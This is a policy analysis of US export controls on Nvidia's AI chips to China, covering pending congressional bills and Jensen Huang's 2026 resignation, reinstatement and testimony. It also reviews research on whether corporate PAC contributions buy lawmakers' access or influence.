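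An AI chip needs an export licence if its performance exceeds a set threshold and it is going to a restricted country. Nvidia can ship an ordinary gaming card to Germany without a licence, but it needs one to ship an H200, a data-centre chip one generation older than its Blackwell line, to a cloud company in Shanghai. BIS also announces whether it will review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means refusing nearly all of them, or under "case-by-case review", which means weighing each one. Switching between the two can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

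The controls still apply after the first sale. If a Malaysian company buys H200s legally and resells them to China without a licence, it breaks US law. But the resale happens abroad, often between companies Nvidia has never dealt with, so the US government may not find out.

Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips without any chip crossing a border, for example by paying a data centre in Singapore to run their software. Congress wrote the 2018 act mainly with the movement of goods and technology in mind, so the government's power over rentals is less certain.

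Congress can ban a chip sale by statute, require notice before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves one, or give BIS new powers over chip rentals. A president can loosen a BIS rule in days, but a statutory ban lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it.

### The rules on China since 2025

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within earlier limits |
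| July and August 2025 | The administration agreed to license the H20, and Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Nvidia said it was applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide |
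| December 2026 | BIS still reviewed H200 sales case by case, and the administration barred Blackwell sales |

In nine months, the administration went from blocking the H20 to considering licences for a chip several times as powerful, while Congress passed no law on the matter.

Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 put its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, at $17.1 billion, or 13% of the total. In the following quarter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because the H20 decision had left it with chips and supply orders it could not use. It also reported being unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

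Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It has stopped selling H200s under licence, but in its latest quarter it still made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips, a little over half its quarterly average there in the year to January 2025. Herald Economy's statement that Nvidia had lost nearly all its Chinese market is therefore plausible for advanced AI chips but not for everything Nvidia sells.

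### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and argued that the bill would restrict trade to solve a problem that did not exist. Supporters answered that American start-ups and universities were struggling to get chips. If Nvidia was right about its customers, it would have lost few sales by putting Americans first, but it would still have had to prove for each export that no American buyer was waiting.

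Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, raised the matter with Huang in December 2026. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, Faisal reports. That sum matches what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025, so it overstates what the company spent against the bill. The White House also wanted the measure removed, which makes it hard to know how much Nvidia's efforts mattered.

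### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to catch smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed for inspections of data centres, statements from companies, or location signals from the chips themselves.

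The signals locate a chip by timing. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The method shows roughly where the chip is but not who is using it, so it would not detect the developer in Beijing who rents chips in Singapore.

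Nvidia argued in August 2025 that governments should not require back doors or "kill switches" in chips, because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American products. A location check is much less intrusive than a switch that turns the chip off. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

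Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips' locations. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. His account is still believable because Nvidia already offers software that can report a chip's location. The remaining objections concern cost, security and customers' trust more than whether tracking is possible.

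### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks introduced the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It would require a licence for each export of advanced AI chips to countries including China, Russia and Iran, and forbid blanket approvals, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks's office said the version in the Senate defence bill would also write the administration's ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months.

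The ban would cover chips of Blackwell quality. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. If BIS wanted to let a Chinese cloud company buy 50,000 H200s, for example, opponents in Congress could try to block the licence before the chips shipped. But Congress would probably have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, so a determined president could usually still allow the sale.

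The bill would cost Nvidia little revenue at first, since the company already isn't allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China. But Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump changes his mind, as he did on the H20 and H200. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the ban would run until about mid-2028.

Nvidia mainly objects to limits on older chips. Huang told senators on 3 December that American companies should be able to sell earlier generations abroad if the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The bill falls between the two positions because it would still allow H200 sales with a licence.

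Related language backed by Senator Dave McCormick would cover remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. NVIDIA said on 30 November that it supported a law giving the Commerce Department explicit authority for its remote access rules.

### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give their governments 150 days to align their own rules. Nvidia does not make these machines and might benefit from the bill, because Chinese rivals such as Huawei would find it harder to produce chips that replace Nvidia's.

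Senators moved to add the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts to the defence bill in July 2026. Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

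Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. He signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed.

On 7 December the three measures were still not law. Their chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier. The measures did not include the No Advanced Chips for the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Act, a 2025 House bill that will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it separately.

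Banks also said that more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. The Reagan National Defense Survey found 57% in favour of strict limits on such sales and 36% against, while 64% thought chip trade policy should prioritise denying China a military advantage over sales abroad. Banks appears to have used the 64% figure for the question about limiting sales, though clear majorities supported both positions.

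### Whether sales make China dependent

Huang argues that Chinese developers will get chips from some supplier, and that the United States is better off if that supplier is American. The developers would then write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes switching to another supplier expensive. American companies would keep the revenue, and the U.S. government could withhold chips in a crisis. Critics answer that each advanced chip gives China more computing power for AI, including military AI, and that China will replace Nvidia as soon as it can.

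The controls' effectiveness depends largely on whether Chinese companies can get similar chips elsewhere. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half while local rivals grew. This is evidence that Nvidia lost customers, but not that those customers found enough chips of the same quality. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. Smuggling also suggests that equal chips are hard to get in China, since few buyers would pay smugglers' prices and risk being cut off if they could easily buy such chips at home.

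Another premise is that sales would keep Chinese companies using American technology. Companies used to Nvidia's software do find it hard to switch. But when the US government allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. A government that wants its industry to be self-sufficient can use imports until local manufacturers catch up.

Even if China stayed dependent, the United States might gain less leverage than Huang suggests. Suppose a Chinese developer has 10,000 domestic chips and buys 20,000 equally powerful ones from Nvidia, tripling its computing power. If Washington stops sales two years later, the developer loses access to newer Nvidia chips and perhaps to technical support, but the 20,000 chips keep working.

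In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American ones. This reply fits poorly with the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. If the Chinese military avoids those chips because Washington could cut off the supply, Chinese companies have a similar reason to avoid them.

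Huang's case for selling chips to China is strongest for those that Chinese manufacturers can already match, because those sales add little to China's capabilities and take revenue from its chip industry. It is weakest for Blackwell chips. The H200 is harder to judge, and the assessment could change within a year or two as Chinese chips improve.

### Huang's resignation and return

CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections, amid allegations of affairs. One relationship became a matter for Congress because it involved Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect she has ties to Chinese intelligence. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After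 Trump Intervention* (2026) reported that China has denied the espionage allegations and that attempts to reach her were unsuccessful.

The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said Nvidia would not rehire Huang because his actions conflicted with its code of conduct. Less than a week later, on 23 November, the board reinstated him. Nvidia said information from the US government had made directors confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its market value, but did not recover all their losses since the resignation.

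Trump said he had pressed the board to bring Huang back, according to CNA's *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026). He also said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", as quoted in PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Because the administration wanted Huang back, it was a poor source of independent advice on whether his return was safe.

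Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of putting his own finances before national security. Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review of his disclosures. A White House spokesperson said that outside institutions manage his investments and that neither he nor his family can direct them.

### The questioning in Congress

Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, voluntarily agreed to answer questions from House committees. Moolenaar and two other Republican chairmen said they wanted answers about "mass smuggling" of Nvidia's products and their diversion to the Chinese military, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026).

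The House interview on 1 December was held under oath and behind closed doors, and lasted more than 11 hours. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) listed questions about Megaspeed that he could not answer, including how many chips it had bought, what checks Nvidia had made and why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

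The count alone does not show whether he was hiding anything. The head of a very large company might not know its sales to one customer, and witnesses under oath have a legal reason to avoid guessing. But this customer was central to the inquiry, and the committee noted that he had 27 days to prepare.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. The phrase resembles a legal test in the export regulations, under which a seller can "know" that a buyer will divert chips if it is aware of a high probability of diversion and deliberately avoids finding out. The chairmen made no finding that Nvidia had met that test.

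Teter's interview followed on 2 December. Moolenaar said Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party not to move critical technology to the United States, as a condition of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020. Chinese regulators had to approve the deal, and they publicly attached conditions about supplying Chinese customers. Moolenaar's account is a critic's summary of testimony and may not reflect the agreement's actual wording.

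Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Nvidia sells many chips to computer manufacturers, whose products pass through several more companies, so both statements can be true. Huang told Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that it was hard to know who the final users were because they were not Nvidia's customers.

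Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Nvidia replied that the testimony had made clear that the company complies with export control laws. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

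Huang was more apologetic in his prepared remarks, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*). Banks said this contradicted what Huang had told senators in private meetings.

### Nvidia's new compliance programme

Nvidia had announced tighter controls on 30 November, the day before the House interview. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for government audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold.

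The requirement would make it harder for a neocloud in Malaysia to secretly resell its chips. A smuggler could disconnect the chips, but their going offline would be a warning sign. As announced, the requirement did not cover every foreign buyer, and Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, and a national security team whose head reports to Huang. The board has a committee on export controls. Reporting to the board matters because senators' complaints were partly about Huang's judgement.

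The company also said it trusted Congress to limit which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. It had fought the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, which prompted Banks to ask Huang whether he was now in favour. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to. Nvidia may have changed its view, or it may have decided that some law was coming and that it would be better off helping to shape it.

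On the day of Huang's return, the Revolving Door Project (2026) went beyond calls for new rules and urged people to shun Nvidia's directors and trade associations. A member of Congress who agreed would presumably also refuse money from NVPAC.

### The committees in 2027

The Senate Banking Committee planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear. Any inquiry that continues after 3 January 2027 will pass to the committees of a new Congress. The majority party in each chamber chooses the chairs, who decide what to investigate and which bills get a hearing. The House must also vote to renew the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which is not permanent.

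Scott would normally remain chairman of the Banking Committee if Republicans held the majority, and Warren would be next in line for the post if Democrats won it. Both support the three chip bills. Warren would probably be tougher on the administration's role in the sales, and she said at the December hearing that she would fight to rein in AI development in the coming Congress. A change of party would therefore do little to ease Nvidia's problems with exports and might cause it more difficulty over AI regulation.

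## Whether corporate committee money influences lawmakers

The argument that a corporate PAC buys influence has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Contributions bring access to lawmakers.
2. Access changes what lawmakers do.
3. Contributions within the legal limits are large enough to have these effects.
4. The company gains from what the lawmakers then do.

Defenders of PACs use much the same list to argue that influence is unlikely. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* describes expecting influence as "asking a lot of $10,000 per election cycle", the most that an established PAC can give one candidate for a primary and a general election.

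### Access, influence and bribery

Access means getting time and attention from a lawmaker or senior aide. It has little value in itself, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out, but it gives a group a chance to affect how lawmakers draft a bill and change it in committee. Influence means that a lawmaker acts differently than she otherwise would. Bribery means that an official takes something of value in return for an official act.

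Suppose NVPAC gives a senator $3,500, and her chief of staff then agrees to a meeting with Nvidia's lobbyists that he would otherwise have refused. The contribution has gained Nvidia access. If the lobbyists persuade the senator to drop an amendment on chip exports, they have influenced her, which is legal. If she promised to drop it in exchange for the contribution, that is bribery, even if she already planned to drop it.

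A lawmaker who simply meets with donors first is unlikely to face a bribery charge. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that arranging a meeting is not, by itself, an official act.

### Why recipients' votes are poor evidence

*Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) reviews research finding that interest groups tend to give to lawmakers who already agree with them and to those with more power over procedure. This makes it easy to mistake a lawmaker's existing agreement with a donor for the donor's influence.

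Lawmakers who receive money from a company's PAC can side with the company far more often than other lawmakers do, even if the money changes no votes. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 favour chip sales to China, and a company's PAC gives to 50 of these supporters and five of the opponents. If all members vote according to their existing views, 50 of the 55 recipients (91%) side with the company, compared with ten of the other 45 members (22%).

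Energy companies gave nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign, and some people saw a later decision in their favour as repayment. But Trump had supported the industry since the start of his candidacy, and the economist Jörg Spenkuch pointed out in Kellogg Insight (2017), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that nobody knew what Trump would have done without the money.

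Kalla and Broockman explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that the same kind of comparison can also hide real influence. Suppose the PAC gives nothing to its 60 supporters and contributes only to 20 wavering lawmakers who would otherwise have voted against it. If ten of them change their minds, half of the recipients vote with the company, compared with three-quarters of everyone else. The contributions look useless or even harmful, although they won ten votes.

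### Whether contributions bring access

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment in the summer of 2013. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet with about a dozen local CREDO members. These people had all donated to political campaigns, but only the emails to about a third of the offices, chosen at random, described them as donors. The rest described them only as constituents.

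| Who attended for the office | Told they were donors | Told they were constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Offices were no more likely to grant a meeting to donors, but they sent more senior people when they did. Because offices were assigned to the two groups at random, this is good evidence that the word "donors" caused the difference. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the top row represents eight offices in one group and three in the other.

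The emails did not say that anyone had given to the lawmaker they were sent to. Kalla and Broockman argue that a large cheque handed over in person would probably have at least as much effect. But they compared donors with constituents the office may never have heard of. A company with well-known lobbyists can often get a meeting without contributing, so it would probably gain less access from a PAC.

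*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no evidence that donors had an advantage in an experiment with public records requests to cities and towns in five states. This does not contradict Kalla and Broockman, because the law generally requires a city to answer such a request whoever sends it, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

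### Why PACs follow committee seats

Business PACs behave as though contributions bring access. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer 2016) studied members of Congress who lost their committee seats against their will, which happens when a party loses many seats in an election and has to give up places on committees. The industries that a committee oversaw cut their contributions to the members who had left it and gave to its new members from the other party instead. An earlier version of *Money in Exile* (Powell 2014) found that partisan groups gave more to the members who had lost their places.

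Switching donations from one party to the other when a committee's membership changes makes much more sense for a PAC that wants to talk to whoever is writing the bill than for one that only wants to support like-minded politicians.

*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) uses data on 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014. In a simple comparison, committee members received nearly four times as much money as other legislators from the industries their committee oversaw. But many had attracted more of this money even before they joined. When Fouirnaies and Hall followed the same legislators over time, joining the committee raised these contributions by only about 25%.

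Donations rose most from insurance, which states regulate heavily, and barely rose from defence, which states have little control over. Industries unrelated to the committee mostly gave no more than before. Donations rose more for legislators who gained the power to assign committee seats than for those who joined a relevant committee, so donors seem to understand the process well.

All this is evidence of what PACs think they get for their contributions, and they could be mistaken. In a summary for general readers, Fouirnaies and Hall (2017) acknowledged that it is very difficult to show that contributions directly affect policy.

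### Whether access changes what lawmakers do

Kalla and Broockman's experiment cannot settle this question. Only nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, and the proportion was the same among offices told about donors as among the others. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

Earlier research on contributions and lawmakers' behaviour is inconsistent. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, a 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, found that more than 75% of the research on campaign finance was inconclusive or pointed in opposite directions, according to Kalla and Broockman. Many of the studies could not tell whether money influenced lawmakers or went to those who already agreed with the donors, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Still, if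 PACs routinely bought floor votes in Congress, researchers would probably have found clearer signs of it by now.

Contributions may also influence lawmakers in ways that floor votes don't show. Powell notes in *Money and Internal Influence in Congress* that a connection between contributions and floor votes is unlikely, because the votes are highly visible and trading them for money is legally risky. Lobbyists probably have the most effect earlier, while lawmakers are drafting a bill, as the public radio station WFDD reported in a story on tax legislation. For example, a chip export bill needs a performance threshold to determine which chips it covers. A senator could quietly get the threshold raised to spare one of Nvidia's products, then vote for the bill along with everyone else.

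WFDD's story described a study that linked corporate tax benefits to lobbying and contributions aimed at the two committees that write tax law. It described the effects as long-term, rather than as an immediate favour for each contribution. Such effects are plausible, but companies that lobby and contribute to these committees may also have better tax lawyers, which could explain some of the benefits.

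Money could also help a company without changing the opinions of the lawmaker who receives it. Hojnacki and Kimball argue that groups lobby their allies on a committee first because those allies can persuade colleagues and shape the bill. *What Role Do Interest Groups Play in House Committees?* found that groups with more allies on committees were also more likely to report getting what they wanted from Congress. A company may therefore benefit if its contribution helps a friendly lawmaker stay in office or encourages her to spend more time on its issue. Comparing her votes before and after the contribution would miss this benefit.

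The best recent evidence that donors affect lawmakers' work comes from a study of donors' deaths. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) looked at the 1,000 largest individual donors in each of six election cycles from 2008 to 2018. It identified 278 deaths and examined what happened to the House candidates those donors had supported. A donor's death is rarely related to how a politician votes, so this design largely removes the problem of donors choosing politicians who already agree with them.

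The death of a top donor reduced a candidate's chance of election by about 2.8 percentage points. Candidates who won after losing a donor voted more closely with their party and sponsored bills on fewer subjects. While a donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. After the donor died, roughly three-quarters of these legislators stopped sponsoring such bills. That figure probably exaggerates the donors' influence, because legislators' interests change from one Congress to the next and some would have stopped anyway.

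These results are about unusually rich and well-connected people. They make it more plausible that a relationship with a donor changes what a lawmaker works on, but they don't show that a $5,000 cheque from a PAC can have the same effect.

### Whether small sums are enough

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies didn't spend far more on campaign contributions if these could buy valuable policies. The title of Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder's review refers to this puzzle. Battaglini and colleagues put total campaign spending in a recent two-year cycle at about $22 billion, while the federal government spends about $6 trillion a year. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), the published version of the committee study, reports that roughly 95% of publicly traded US companies had never contributed to a campaign.

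Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that contributions buy little influence and that people mostly give because they like taking part in politics. Top managers at large companies gave an average of about $7,500 in the 1997–98 election cycle, although the law allowed $25,000. If giving were a profitable investment, they would presumably have given much closer to the limit.

Another explanation is that a group with a lot of money may not need to spend it to have influence. A senator might avoid angering a super PAC with $100 million because it could back her opponent. A corporate PAC cannot make that kind of threat, since it can give her opponent at most $5,000 per election.

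Battaglini and colleagues propose that publicly recorded contributions are only a small part of what major donors provide. A donor might also introduce a candidate to other donors, raise money at a dinner or give to a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its funding. The effects of a donor's death did not depend on how much the donor had given directly, but they were stronger for more prominent donors.

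Companies also have other ways to please politicians, such as charitable giving. Bertrand, Bombardini and their coauthors estimated that about 7% of US corporate charitable giving is politically motivated, which is 2.5 times as much as PACs contribute in a year. Charitable gifts are much harder to trace than PAC contributions. Milyo, Primo and Groseclose argued in *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective* (2000) that researchers focus so much on PAC money partly because it is easy to observe.

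A small contribution could therefore matter as part of a longer relationship, or because it gets someone invited to a fundraiser. The amount itself is unlikely to matter to the candidate, since $3,500 is less than 0.02% of the cost of a $20 million Senate campaign.

### Whether companies gain

*Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov, 2009) offers the best-known evidence that companies profit from contributions. In data on corporate PAC contributions from 1979 to 2004, the shares of companies that supported more candidates later performed better. The link was strongest for companies that supported many politicians from their home state.

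Stock returns are useful because they can capture benefits that nobody has thought to look for, such as a regulation that never appears. But companies that give to many candidates differ from those that don't, and may be better managed or in industries that were about to do well. Statistical controls can account only for the differences that researchers know about and can measure.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported on a study of political giving and stock returns whose researchers thought the rate of return looked too high. They suspected that the contributions stood in for other spending or favours missing from the records. Hardly any of the contributions came near the legal maximum, and it would be strange for so many companies to give less if a $10,000 gift reliably raised a company's value.

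Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch looked for a fairer comparison, as they explain in a summary for the Cato Institute. Using data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades, they focused on very close elections in which a company had given to only one of the candidates. A few hundred votes can decide such a race almost by chance, so companies whose candidate barely won should be similar to those whose candidate barely lost. If the connection to a lawmaker were valuable, shares in the companies that backed winners should rise more.

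Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found that companies' share returns after an election were practically identical whether the candidates they had supported won or lost. This held for large companies, for Senate races and for elections after *Citizens United*. They also checked whether a company's shares rose during Senate campaigns as betting odds on its candidate improved, and again found little effect. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value from one more of its supported candidates holding office.

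Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method but found a very different result. After close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections, shares of companies that had backed the winner did 1.7% to 6.8% better than shares of companies that had backed the loser. Special elections have the advantage that fewer other political events affect share prices on the same day. But close ones are rare, so a handful of unusual races could affect the result. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's much larger sample is the better guide to the average effect.

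*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around key legal decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving. The decisions had no apparent effect on the value of the companies concerned. If contributions had been earning these companies huge returns, restrictions on giving should have lowered their share prices.

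The close-election results do not rule out influence. If Nvidia's PAC supports a senator who narrowly loses, it can contribute to the winner the following month and perhaps get the same access. In that case, Nvidia's share price would not react to the election result, even if contributions do bring valuable access. The studies also measure an average across thousands of companies, so they could miss a few cases in which a contribution made a big difference.

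An effect too small for these studies to detect could be worth a lot to Nvidia. The company was worth roughly $4 trillion after Huang's reinstatement in November 2026, so 0.3% of its value was about $12 billion.

### The defence of corporate PACs

Defenders argue that the sums are too small to corrupt anyone. This is a convincing reply to the claim that PACs buy votes outright, since a member of Congress would be risking prison for a tiny part of her campaign budget. It is a less convincing reply to the claim that PACs buy access, because Kalla and Broockman's emails mentioned no amount and donors still got meetings with more senior people.

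Disclosure is a better defence. Anyone can use public records to see which candidates a corporate PAC supports and compare the list with their committee seats and votes. Much of what researchers know about business giving comes from these records. If companies closed their PACs and gave more to nonprofits with secret donors, the public would know less about their political activity. But the records only help if someone checks them, and they don't show what lobbyists and lawmakers discussed.

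Companies also point out that their PACs give to both parties, which suggests they aren't trying to put one party in power. But a company that wants access to whoever wins would also give to both, so this does little to answer critics who object to donors getting special access.

### Candidates who refuse the money

For decades, some candidates have promised not to take money from corporate PACs. Richter and Werner describe a series of these pledges in the 1990s and 2000s. Herb Kohl, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, campaigned as "nobody's Senator but yours". Candidates who made these pledges usually said they wanted to limit business influence on elections and policy.

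More Democrats made such pledges in 2026, according to a report by the news site NOTUS, quoted by Political Wire (2026) in August. Candidates who give up PAC cheques have to raise the money elsewhere. One House Democrat complained of having to choose between committee work and meetings with individual donors. If the replacement donors are rich, the lawmaker may spend more time with wealthy people than before.

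The pledge might also win votes. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, found that Democrats who take corporate super PAC money do significantly worse against a Republican than Democrats who reject outside PAC money. This finding is only loosely relevant to NVPAC, an ordinary PAC whose cheques candidates can refuse, because they have no legal power to stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf.

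Many pledges to refuse corporate PAC money still allow candidates to receive it indirectly through leadership PACs, which politicians use to raise money for their colleagues. For example, NVPAC could give $5,000 to a senior Democrat's leadership PAC, which could then give $5,000 to a candidate who has taken such a pledge. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that candidates in several competitive districts, including in Pennsylvania and California, were in this position.

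Michael Beckel of Issue One told NOTUS that the distinction still matters, because a company has less access to the candidate when its money goes through someone else's PAC. He is probably right, since the candidate may not know that Nvidia's employees supplied any of the $5,000 and has no particular reason to thank them. But the senior Democrat does know, and may have more say over legislation. Even politicians about to retire raise money this way, and Political Wire's *Departing Lawmakers Lean on Lobbyists for Cash* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, notes that a donation can still get a lobbyist valuable time with them.

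A pledge therefore removes one reason for a lawmaker to favour a company, but doesn't prevent the company from lobbying her. If she already supports chip sales to China, she will probably keep supporting them without a donation.

### What NVPAC could add for Nvidia

Nvidia won its biggest recent victories in Washington, on H20 and H200 sales and on the GAIN AI Act, before NVPAC existed.

A few thousand dollars from NVPAC would not improve Nvidia's access to the president, which could hardly be better. Trump has a close personal relationship with Huang, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). After the reinstatement, Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure", as quoted in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

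Nvidia's gift to the White House ballroom was also far larger than anything NVPAC could give. The company gave $25 million, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). NVPAC would need 64 years to raise that much at $390,000 a year, the middle estimate of its receipts. Senator Chuck Schumer has linked the gift to Trump's handling of the intelligence allegations around Huang.

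Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman from New York, said Huang had testified that the administration asked Nvidia for the donation, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). According to the article's headline, the request came before the administration approved chip sales to China. That timing is a fair reason to ask whether the donation was made in exchange for the approval, but it does not prove that it was. Trump may have approved the sales because Huang persuaded him, because he wanted the government's share of the revenue, or partly because of the donation. As with the energy companies, nobody knows what he would have done without it.

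Nvidia also has good access to Congress, but it has not persuaded lawmakers to agree with it. Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'* (2026) reported that members of both parties attacked Huang at the Senate hearing in December.

NVPAC is most likely to improve Nvidia's access to lawmakers who don't know the company well, and there will be many of them in January 2027. Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterms, according to PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats more 2028 campaign* (2026). Occhino said Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was expected to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, which implies that his party will control the Senate. Democrats will replace some Republicans on committees. If NVPAC behaves like the business PACs that Powell and Grimmer studied, it will give more to those Democrats.

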